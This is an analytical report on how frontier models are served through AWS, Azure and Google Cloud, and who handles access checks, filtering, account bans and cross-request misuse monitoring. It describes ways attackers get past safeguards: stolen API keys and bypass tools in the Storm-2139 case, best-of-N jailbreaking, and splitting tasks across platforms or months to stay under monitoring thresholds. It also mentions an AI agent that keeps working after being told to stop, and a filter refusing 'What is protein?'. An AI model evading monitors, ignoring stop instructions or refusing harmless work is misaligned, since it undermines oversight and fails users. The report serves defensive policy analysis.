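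The Google-managed version, however, might solve the Dutch bank's problem with Foundry. A customer can keep processing within the European Union by choosing an EU endpoint, which costs 10% more than the global one. The same model can therefore be acceptable on one cloud but not on another for reasons unrelated to the model.

Even on the Google-managed service, the customer has to turn on logging, as on Bedrock. Google Cloud recommends keeping a 30-day log of prompts and outputs to track misuse by the customer's own users, and Anthropic gives similar advice. There is a separate dispute over who keeps conversations and for how long. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing them under the customer's control on all three clouds.

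### OpenAI's models on other companies' clouds

OpenAI's models on Azure are run differently from Claude on the same cloud. According to InfoQ, Microsoft runs the inference, keeps data within Azure's boundary and offers European data zones. This broadly matches the rule in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* for models that Microsoft hosts and sells by usage. Under that rule, Microsoft is the data processor and does not share prompts or outputs with the company that made the model, though it may share the customer's contact details and usage volume. The rule covers an older version of the Foundry portal and is not specific to OpenAI, so a buyer should still check the terms for the OpenAI model it wants.

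A customer can therefore use one Microsoft portal to deploy a model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic, and have a different company in charge of each. If the retailer asked Microsoft to investigate a suspicious conversation, Microsoft would be the operator if the conversation was with the OpenAI model, but would largely just provide the platform if it was with the Anthropic one.

AWS supplies the inference system for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, as it does for Claude. Amazon (2026) began a limited preview of them in April, made the GPT-5.6 models generally available in July and added GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers do not have to share their data with OpenAI to use GPT-6 Astra. Amazon also advertises "zero operator access" at the chip for the GPT-5.6 models, a design meant to give its own staff no technical way to reach customer data there.

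The brand name can also mislead users about who runs the model. Customers can set up Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to send its requests to Bedrock. AWS then runs the model, although a programmer could reasonably assume that OpenAI was processing the code, because both the application and the model are OpenAI's.

This is good for privacy, but it means fewer people can notice misuse. In August, Amazon added two OpenAI models for cybersecurity work, designed so that "no one can access customer prompts or outputs". Automated checks may still work, but human reviewers at AWS and OpenAI could not read a suspicious conversation. Amazon offers these models only to eligible customers, which makes sense because screening customers matters more when nobody can read their prompts or the outputs afterwards.

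Google added OpenAI's models to its catalogue as a private preview on 21 October 2026. OpenAI promised customers Google Cloud's access controls and data governance. According to Digital Matters, the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, but neither company had said who runs the serving software from day to day. Google runs that software for one version of Claude but not the other, so its role with Claude doesn't establish who runs it for OpenAI's models.

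### Government clouds and classified networks

AWS GovCloud (US) is a separate part of AWS for government work, since governments often want their computing kept apart from everyone else's. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), verified public-sector security teams can use three Claude models there. One is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to a limited set of customers.

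AWS is probably the operator. Anthropic offers Claude Platform on AWS in AWS's commercial regions, which do not include GovCloud, and directs customers who need FedRAMP High or certain US military security levels to Bedrock. But this is an inference from two other product descriptions, so an agency should not base a purchase on it.

Classified networks are harder to assess. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by Palantir, a defence contractor, and cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes the dispute that followed. On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation. The question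 alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic disputes that it was meant to express disapproval of any particular operation.

The executive's question suggests that Anthropic could see very little, if anything, of how the military was using its model. A company with access to the traffic would have had less need to ask. The evidence is not conclusive, because secrecy rules might have kept the executive from records that a few cleared colleagues could read.

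Most of the public argument was about which uses to allow. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and an official told Axios that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic would be unworkable. Both positions depend on someone being able to tell what the model is being used for. If Anthropic cannot, its prohibitions rely on the honesty of Palantir and the military, and on whatever Claude's training leads it to refuse.

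Scientific American does not give either side's account of whether Anthropic could change the model or switch it off. That depends largely on how the network is built and who maintains it, which cannot be inferred from the label "classified". If the network has no outside connection, the lab cannot update or disable the model on its own, and someone inside has to load or remove the weights. The lab has more control if its own cleared staff maintain the system or if the network accepts remote updates.

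The Pentagon also had a way to cut off the use of Claude, though a cruder one. In February 2026 it was threatening to name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could have forced contractors to remove Claude from sensitive work. An agency that relies on a model during an operation has good reason to fear that the company could disable the model, while people who worry about misuse may want the company to have that power. A contract should therefore specify who can see how the model is used, who can change it and who can stop it, because an agency cannot safely infer one of these from another.

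### Questions for the buyer

The garden retailer needs less detail than the Pentagon, but it should be able to answer these questions before it signs:

1. What exactly is the product? "Claude on AWS" is not precise enough. The address to which the retailer's software sends its prompts can help here, since addresses for the AWS-operated service contain "bedrock" and those for the Anthropic-operated one contain "aws-external-anthropic".
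2. Which company's staff run the inference software, and which company should the retailer call at night if something goes wrong? Where two companies are involved, the retailer's engineers should save both sets of request identifiers. Claude Platform on AWS returns one number for AWS's support staff and another for Anthropic's.
3. Who processes the prompts and outputs, and can anyone else read the ones that a safety system flags? A promise to store data on Azure or AWS answers neither part.
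4. Where can a prompt go under the settings the retailer has actually chosen? A Swedish address or an AWS bill is not an answer, and the seller should say whether it can change the location without notice.
5. Whose audit report covers this service by name? The buyer should ask for the report and look for the product in its scope, as a certificate for the cloud as a whole may leave it out.
6. Who guarantees the service, and who decides when to retire the model? On Google's managed version of Claude, Google sets the retirement date. On Foundry, Anthropic's schedule applies.
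7. Do the answers hold for every model the retailer might use, including the next one? On Foundry, an upgrade from Opus to Fable can change where the prompts run.

The answers should include a date and the source document, because the arrangements can change. If a retailer had recorded in June 2026 that Claude Platform on AWS might process its data outside AWS, that answer would have been wrong for any workspace it created in October. If it had recorded in July that "Claude on Google Cloud" meant a service run by Google, it would have needed to check again before the end of the year.

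## Assigning blocking, customer checks and account enforcement

Cloud providers and model developers share the work of keeping misusers away from a model, even when only one of them operates it. On Bedrock, AWS operates Claude and can suspend customers, but Anthropic supplies some of the filters, writes the usage policy that AWS enforces, and approves customers for its most restricted models.

### Deciding who may have access

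Most models on Bedrock are open to anyone with an AWS account and a valid payment method. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, new customers of Anthropic's models must also fill in a form giving their company's name, website and industry, what they want Claude for, and whether people outside the company will use it. Students can give a GitHub profile instead of a company website. Customers get access as soon as they submit the form, so it records what they declare without verifying it.

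A declaration can still be useful later. If the garden retailer wrote "online help assistant" and its account then sent thousands of requests about breaking into networks, the mismatch would be a good reason to investigate. But Bedrock accepts requests at two addresses, and AWS requires the form at only one of them. A customer can use Claude Fable 5.1 at the other without describing its business. The same customer would need the form for Fable 5.2, which Bedrock serves only at the address that requires it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. There is no obvious safety reason for the difference.

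Customers who are turned away may learn very little about why. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a post on AWS's help forum, a customer with a valid card and no overdue bills describes being told that the account was "not authorized" to submit the form. The customer was advised to open a support case but was not told whether AWS or Anthropic had objected. This is a single complaint, so it does not show how often this happens.

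Approval matters much more for Claude Mythos, because AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. Customer checks have to do the job that the classifiers do on Fable. Anthropic and AWS began with an allow-list for an earlier version, giving priority to companies critical to the internet and to people who maintain open-source software. Organisations did not apply for access but were contacted by AWS's account staff if they were on the list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

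Amazon describes Mythos 5 participants as "approved by Anthropic", but according to Anthropic's guide to Bedrock, AWS's platform sets the access criteria for each Claude model. Both can be true if Anthropic chooses the customers and AWS controls technical access. That would be sensible, since Anthropic knows what the model can do and AWS knows who owns each account. This division would still leave unclear which company can remove a partner that misbehaves, and how quickly. Mythos 5 customers on Bedrock must also agree to share data with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*.

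Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sits between open access and the allow-list, and is for security professionals whose legitimate work looks like hacking. To apply, a customer that uses Claude through a cloud first links its cloud account to an Anthropic account. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* now lists ways to apply on all three big clouds, though on Bedrock the customer must first join a separate scheme for storing and monitoring conversations. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, offered the programme on Microsoft Foundry but not on Bedrock or Google's platform, so a security firm with approval for its work on Foundry could not have applied for it on the other two.

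In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the "know your customer" rules under which banks learn what is normal for each client and look harder at risky ones. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. The comparison is good, but unlike a bank, Anthropic is vetting another company's clients and has to ask them to prove which cloud account is theirs.

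A lab that is willing to check users may still be unable to verify what it needs to know. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A form and a payment card would have done little to establish nationality. For a product like the retailer's assistant, somebody would have had to verify the shoppers' nationality.

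Customers also control which models their own staff can use. AWS recommends that they block every model except those they have approved, because a list of forbidden models goes out of date whenever AWS adds a new model.

### Blocking a harmful request

Four kinds of check can stop a request to Claude on Bedrock. They are easy to confuse because they look much the same to the customer, who gets no answer in any of these cases.

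| Check | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who can change it | What others learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals trained into Claude | Anthropic | AWS, as part of the model | Anthropic, by training a new version | The customer sees a refusal |
| Anthropic's real-time classifiers | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, probably with AWS's help | The customer sees a refusal and its category |
| AWS's checks for abuse and for child abuse images | AWS | AWS | AWS | The customer may get an error or an email; the authorities may get a report |
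| Bedrock Guardrails | AWS supplies the tool and the customer sets the rules | AWS | The customer | The customer decides what to tell its end users |

In the top two rows, a trained refusal is Claude itself declining, whereas a classifier can stop a request that Claude would have answered. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both reach the customer's software labelled as refusals, and that a category identifies the classifier responsible. On Bedrock, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity and biology. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that they can block a prompt before the model starts, at no charge, or cut off a reply partway, with the customer charged for the text already generated. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company has since added classifiers to cheaper models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

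Anthropic's staff cannot access Bedrock's machines, so they presumably need AWS to install an urgent fix to a classifier there. On the services it runs itself, such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic can install the fix alone. A weakness in a classifier could therefore remain unfixed for longer on Bedrock, even though the model and the rules are the same. Anthropic and AWS should agree in advance how to install urgent fixes quickly.

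Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same policies to its most capable models on every cloud, and keeps the real-time classifiers on even for customers with zero data retention. Blocking still applies to these customers because a classifier checks text as it passes through and does not need a stored copy.

Strict filters also block harmless requests. When Fable 5 was new, one writer was moved to a weaker model after asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. AWS warns customers that Fable 5 refuses "materially" more often than earlier Claude models. On Anthropic's own service, customers can have blocked requests passed automatically to another Claude model, but on Bedrock they have to program the retry themselves.

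Checking for child sexual abuse material is a task that suits the host. AWS scans the images customers send and receive, and may block a request. It may also keep the image to confirm what it is and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports. The images are illegal whichever lab's model is involved, so one check by the host makes more sense than a separate check by every lab.

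For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft, as the host, does a larger share of the blocking. It screens prompts and outputs using thresholds that can be set for each customer, and does not share those prompts and outputs with OpenAI. OpenAI influences a particular request mainly through how it trained the model. The customer has one company to complain to, but OpenAI, which knows the model best, cannot see where the filters fail.

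Filters that the customer sets are best for the customer's own rules. The retailer might use Guardrails to keep its assistant from giving medical advice, which neither AWS nor Anthropic forbids. Loosening Guardrails won't lift a block that comes from Anthropic. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* describes legitimate work that can trigger refusals, such as police analysts reading threats or clinics processing notes from patients in crisis. These customers need to know which check stopped them before they can ask the right company for help.

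No filter can detect a purpose that the text does not reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and none revealed the fraud, which was that the studio had told users they were talking to humans. Biology poses a similar problem because the same early research can lead to a cure or a poison. Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to vetted users. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it would do the vetting, but the argument is supported by cases in which researchers working on toxins got help that the classifiers were never designed to block.

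### Suspending an account

AWS can enforce Anthropic's rules as well as its own. A customer accepts Anthropic's licence by using its model for the first time. When AWS's systems find a possible breach of either company's policies, AWS may email questions to the account's registered address. If the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, AWS may then suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock. A retailer that has followed the rules could lose its assistant if the email goes to a former employee's address and nobody reads it.

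For Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS staff carry out any human review of flagged conversations, and AWS does not pass the stored conversations to Anthropic. This protects customers' privacy, but AWS reviewers may have to decide whether a difficult biology question breaks a policy drafted by specialists at Anthropic. Anthropic states that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic on every platform, but on Bedrock it must depend on AWS for much of this enforcement. The agreement between the two companies should at least settle whether AWS tells Anthropic when it suspends an account and whether Anthropic can require a suspension.

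Microsoft enforces its own terms for OpenAI's models on Azure. Software looks for patterns of abuse and selects samples for review by other AI models and, if necessary, Microsoft employees. Some approved customers can have human review switched off. If the automated checks then find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again. This arrangement is reasonable because the customer keeps its privacy only as long as the automated checks find nothing serious.

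Where Anthropic operates the service, it can close accounts itself. It can also require proof of identity when it sees signs that a user is reselling Claude or connecting from a country it does not serve, and it bans the accounts of users who don't provide that proof.

All these companies act on the customer's account, which is imprecise when the customer is a business. Suspending the retailer because of one shopper cuts off all of them. The retailer can block a single login, and should normally have the chance to do so before AWS suspends the whole account. But if the evidence points to the retailer itself, AWS should not warn it first, because a warning would give it time to move elsewhere.

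### Stolen credentials and the Storm-2139 case

Customer checks do not stop someone who misuses a model through the account of a customer who has already passed them. Software usually identifies itself to an AI service with an API key, a long secret code that works like a password. Anyone who copies a customer's key can use the model at that customer's expense.

The best-documented early case involves a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content with Azure OpenAI Service. It sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group had found the keys on public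 websites where customers had left them exposed. Some members wrote tools to get around the safeguards, others sold access with instructions, and the buyers made images, many of them nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the scheme produced thousands of harmful images. It also alleges that the tools copied images made on Azure to a computer at an AWS address, that one defendant had a version aimed at Google Cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had versions that worked with several companies' AI services. Cancelling every stolen Azure key would not have cut off access to the other companies' services. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft could draw on the Azure service's records.

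A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and members began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Only a large company could easily afford such a lawsuit. Customers could replace their leaked keys, but they could hardly trace a network with members in Asia, Europe and the Americas.

By 2026 thieves were using stolen keys for more serious crimes. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who stole a company's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the rightful owners. Another group tricked an AI company's testing system into handing over its keys, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it was after. Anthropic selected these cases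 because they were notable, so they do not measure how common key theft is. In every case, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

The customer has to guard its keys, but the host decides what kind of key to issue. On Bedrock, a short-term key lasts at most twelve hours. A long-term key may never expire, and AWS recommends it only for exploration. Yet AWS's quick-start instructions for Claude Mythos 5, a model it restricts because of the harm it could do if misused, tell customers to generate a long-term key. Following a quick-start guide is arguably exploration, but people tend to keep what they started with, as with the older cloud defaults. A thief with a leaked Mythos key could use the model without going through the approval process.

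### Why a ban need not follow the user

A ban applies to an account, and the same person can have unlinked accounts with Anthropic, AWS and Azure. The Cyber Verification Program links these accounts, but only for people who volunteer. Honest security researchers who join become traceable across platforms, while people planning misuse have an incentive to stay out and keep their accounts separate.

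Resellers make customer checks and account enforcement harder. Anthropic investigated one account and found that it was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Closing the account would stop the reseller for a while, but Anthropic would still not know who that customer was, and the customer could go to another reseller.

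The largest body of evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a normal research method, but labs object when a competitor does it secretly and against their terms, typically through networks of fake accounts. Early in 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese labs, as Lawfare reported. In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba alone. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the volume is too large to come from a few dishonest users.

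Banning accounts may achieve little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled its results. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, which it judged to be less well protected. SenseTime got some of its data without an account, by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

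On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and lists three kinds of route to American models: the labs' own services, cloud providers, and aggregators, which sell access to many labs' models through one connection and hide who the user is. When a lab blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another. The advisory does not show how much of the traffic goes through cloud providers. Chinese officials reject the accusation. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

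Tighter checks at AI labs have not closed other routes to their models. A US House committee found that Chinese users kept using the models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after labs restricted access, as ASIS International reported. Just Security concludes that companies' technical defences are not enough and proposes sanctions. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against the Mythos models, which is encouraging, but few customers can use them, and such a short allow-list would not work for a widely sold product.

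### Sharing account data between companies

The agencies want labs, clouds and aggregators to compare what they see. The argument for this is strong, because a campaign that sends a tenth of its requests through each of ten companies may look unremarkable to all of them, and the customer will not report it. Companies already share some information. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures, and Anthropic gave those companies the relevant details. But Anthropic had already identified the studio. Comparing data to find suspects would mean sharing information about many more accounts, most of them innocent.

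The privacy objection is serious because an abusive account can contain messages from people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and some had included passwords and internal company code. If Anthropic had shared these conversations to help other companies find Moonshot's accounts, it would have exposed people who never chose to deal with Anthropic.

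Sharing account details without conversations avoids most of that harm, but it can still punish the wrong person. When a thief uses a stolen key, the crime appears to be the owner's. If AWS put the retailer's name on a shared list after such a theft, Microsoft and Google could lock the retailer out even though it was the victim. The forum user whom AWS turned away without a reason could at least try another cloud, but might not have that option if the clouds shared a list.

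Competition is also a legitimate concern. Because the clouds also compete with the labs, sharing a list of suspicious accounts reveals some of a company's customers to a rival. A joint blacklist would let competing companies decide together who may buy. Distillation is especially awkward because the suspects often compete with the labs that accuse them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate work, and that American labs themselves face lawsuits over copying other people's material.

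The advisory also recommends that labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is worth less. This might work well against Alibaba, but a wrongly suspected customer would pay full price for worse answers without knowing it. On Bedrock, AWS would be deliberately giving its own customer a worse product, and AWS and the lab would need to agree beforehand on who could order the change. Openly suspending the account is better for anyone who might be innocent, because they can appeal.

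The objections are strongest against sharing whole conversations or unproven suspicions. They are much weaker against a narrow exchange in which a company reports confirmed cases, shares only the details needed to recognise the same actor, marks stolen keys as stolen, and removes each entry after a fixed time. Such an exchange would miss the campaigns that most concern the agencies, those that no single company can confirm alone. It would also need someone with authority to correct a mistake everywhere at once, so that a retailer whose key was stolen does not have to clear its name with each cloud.

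## Assigning monitoring that needs stored conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Companies can detect it by analyzing stored traffic for patterns, which is called cross-request monitoring. This conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), and in the summer of 2026 the conflict became a public dispute between Anthropic, AWS and their customers.

### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

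Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. A real-time classifier that judges each conversation separately has no basis for blocking either one.

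Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a cruder example called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Three hundred nearly identical prompts are hard to explain innocently, even though one odd prompt means little. Someone using a stolen key can also send requests that look ordinary individually and stand out only when compared with the account owner's normal use. The labs also want to catch AI agents that go wrong when no one is misusing them. For example, an agent might keep working after its user told it to stop, without any single step looking alarming.

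Whether monitoring catches an attacker can depend on who holds the records. Suppose an attacker wants help with 40 suspicious tasks in a month, and a platform's alarm sounds when one account reaches 15. If the attacker uses one account on one platform, the alarm sounds with 25 tasks left. If the attacker opens accounts on four platforms that share no data and sends 10 tasks to each, no alarm sounds, even though all four work as intended.

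The platforms could lower the threshold to 10, but the attacker could then open a fifth account and send eight tasks through each. A lower threshold would also flag many more honest customers. Suppose each platform has a million honest accounts that average three suspicious-looking tasks a month, arriving independently and at random (a Poisson distribution). With a threshold of 15, each platform would wrongly flag less than one account a month on average. With a threshold of 10, it would wrongly flag about 1,100. Real customers vary far more than this, and a security firm could reach 15 in a single morning, so the true numbers would probably be higher at both thresholds.

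Spreading the 40 tasks over time works as well as spreading them across platforms. If an attacker sends them to one platform at an even pace over four months, no 30-day record will contain many more than 10. Even if the four platforms combined their data, someone would have to work out that four accounts with different names and payment cards belonged to the same person.

### The 30-day rule and the dispute over Bedrock

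Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models and applies extra rules to them on every platform. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for both to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) for its earlier models. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

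Many Bedrock customers had relied on AWS to keep their prompts and outputs away from the labs. Under the rule, they had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share` to use Fable 5. AWS warned near the end of its launch post that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Nothing changed for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that AWS had given up the main reason to use Bedrock, its position as a neutral party between customers and labs. Without that, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". This goes too far, since customers could still use every earlier model on the old terms. But a company that had bought Bedrock expecting to use each new Claude model privately had a fair complaint.

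Farris also noticed that the two companies gave conflicting accounts of where the data went. AWS told customers that it left AWS, while Anthropic said on its help page that Bedrock data stayed within AWS. He suggested that both could be right if AWS stored the conversations and Anthropic's software and reviewers read them in place, but neither company had confirmed this in writing. Without that confirmation, a hospital's lawyer could not approve the service, because they would have to guess which company had the records.

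His most practical criticism was about how AWS introduced the setting. The default was private, unlike the defaults in the older cloud breaches. But anyone with the right key could change it for a whole account with one command, and the change appeared in a different part of AWS's activity records from most Bedrock events, where a company's monitoring tools might miss it. AWS had designed a rule that let a company block the change across all its accounts, but published the instructions only after the launch.

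Customers in regulated industries raised narrower objections. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called the requirement a "deal breaker". Another user handled health data and had a contract with AWS, which US law requires before an outside company may process patient records. It was unclear whether Anthropic would sign such a contract for data it received through Bedrock. These are anonymous Reddit comments, so they don't show how many customers shared the objections.

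Microsoft's reaction is better evidence that the concern was serious. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Microsoft was meanwhile selling the model to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, the Free Press Journal noted. These positions can be consistent, because a seller can offer a product on stated terms and still decide that the terms don't suit its own secrets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

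On 12 June, AWS removed both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control order. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reported that `provider_data_share` was still compulsory on 5 July, after Fable 5 had returned.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business if competitors did not do the same, but judged it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes this argument, since it accepted those drawbacks, but the argument could still be wrong.

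### Two designs that leave the records with the customer

OpenAI, a competitor, announced a different approach within days. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing, which the company was testing with early customers. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, which stay on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the conversations on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity but no text. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can then take enforcement action, which the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations.

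OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention (ZDR). It keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material so its staff can check them, because US law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Under EFS, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own storage account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send what they find to the customer, whose staff review it. The customer opts in separately to holding the data, managing the keys and having no human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud host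 bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

The two proposals are easier to compare with the Bedrock arrangements if each task has its own column.

| Arrangement | Stores the conversations | Holds the keys | Runs the detector | Receives the alert | Reviews it | Can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, as announced in June | AWS or Anthropic; their accounts differed | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Anthropic and AWS |
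| Fable models on Bedrock since September | AWS | AWS, presumably | AWS | AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| EFS with all options, as announced | Customer | Customer | Anthropic's automated systems | Customer | Customer | Customer; Anthropic can withdraw special terms |
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Customer | Customer, presumably | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer | Customer and OpenAI |
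| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, encrypted | Customer | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer | Customer and OpenAI |

The customer-held designs are attractive to a bank worried about theft. If a thief used a programmer's stolen key, the bank's security team could phone the programmer, cancel the key and search its own systems for the break-in, none of which Anthropic's reviewers could do. The bank's staff also have clearance to read its confidential material. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A garden retailer almost certainly lacks the employees that a large bank already has to do this work around the clock.

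The "runs the detector" column leaves out the hardest technical problem, which is that software ordinarily cannot search encrypted conversations for misuse without first decrypting them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* rightly distinguishes a promise that a lab's employees cannot see the data from a promise that its systems cannot. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software that runs inside the customer's own cloud account. Wells Fargo's security chief said that Anthropic "operates the detection", which sounds more like an outside service with permission to read the bank's files. A bank could cut off internet access for software in its own account, but it would have to trust Anthropic to run an outside service properly.

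Confidential computing might help. It uses hardware that keeps data isolated while in use, even from the machine's owner. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes it in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. It can be combined with attestation, a signed report from the hardware that lets an outsider check which software is running. A customer could then confirm that the program reading its conversations was the one OpenAI had described. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a problem because a lab will want to change its detector quickly when it learns of a new attack, and each new version is a program the customer has not yet examined.

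### When the customer is the suspect

Alerting the customer helps stop a thief, a rogue employee or an out-of-control agent, but not a customer who is the wrongdoer. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught was a paying customer whose business was the deception, so an alert from a system like EFS would have gone to the people running the fraud.

Anthropic has some protection against this because customers must apply for EFS and are not guaranteed access. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable models, but generally only for their own internal applications. The garden retailer's public assistant would not qualify. This restriction is sensible because a company can discipline its employees but knows little about its website's visitors. Anthropic may also withdraw the arrangement from a customer that misuses the model.

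But Anthropic can't withdraw anything unless it learns about the misuse. It has announced that EFS alerts will go directly to the customer and that review by its own employees is not required. It has not announced whether it will receive even a minimal signal that an alert occurred. If it doesn't, a dishonest customer could read the warning, change its methods and continue the misuse.

Private Safety Processing handles this case better, because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can act without the customer's help. But OpenAI would have to act on that label without being able to read the conversations. Suppose it receives a severe cyberattack warning about a firm whose clients hire it to test their networks by breaking into them. OpenAI must either suspend the firm based on the warning alone or wait for an explanation. An honest firm might be unable to share its clients'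 secrets, while a guilty one could refuse to cooperate or share only conversations that make it look innocent. OpenAI needs a rule for customers who don't respond. AWS already has one for Bedrock, where it may suspend an account whose owner does not answer its questions.

A fraudulent company that controls the storage might also delete or alter its conversations before the detector reads them, and neither lab has explained what would prevent this. The model could stop answering whenever the record is missing or incomplete. Bedrock already does something a little like this when it rejects requests to Fable models from accounts that do not permit storage. Such a rule would need exceptions, or a fault in a hospital's storage account could cut off a tool its doctors were using.

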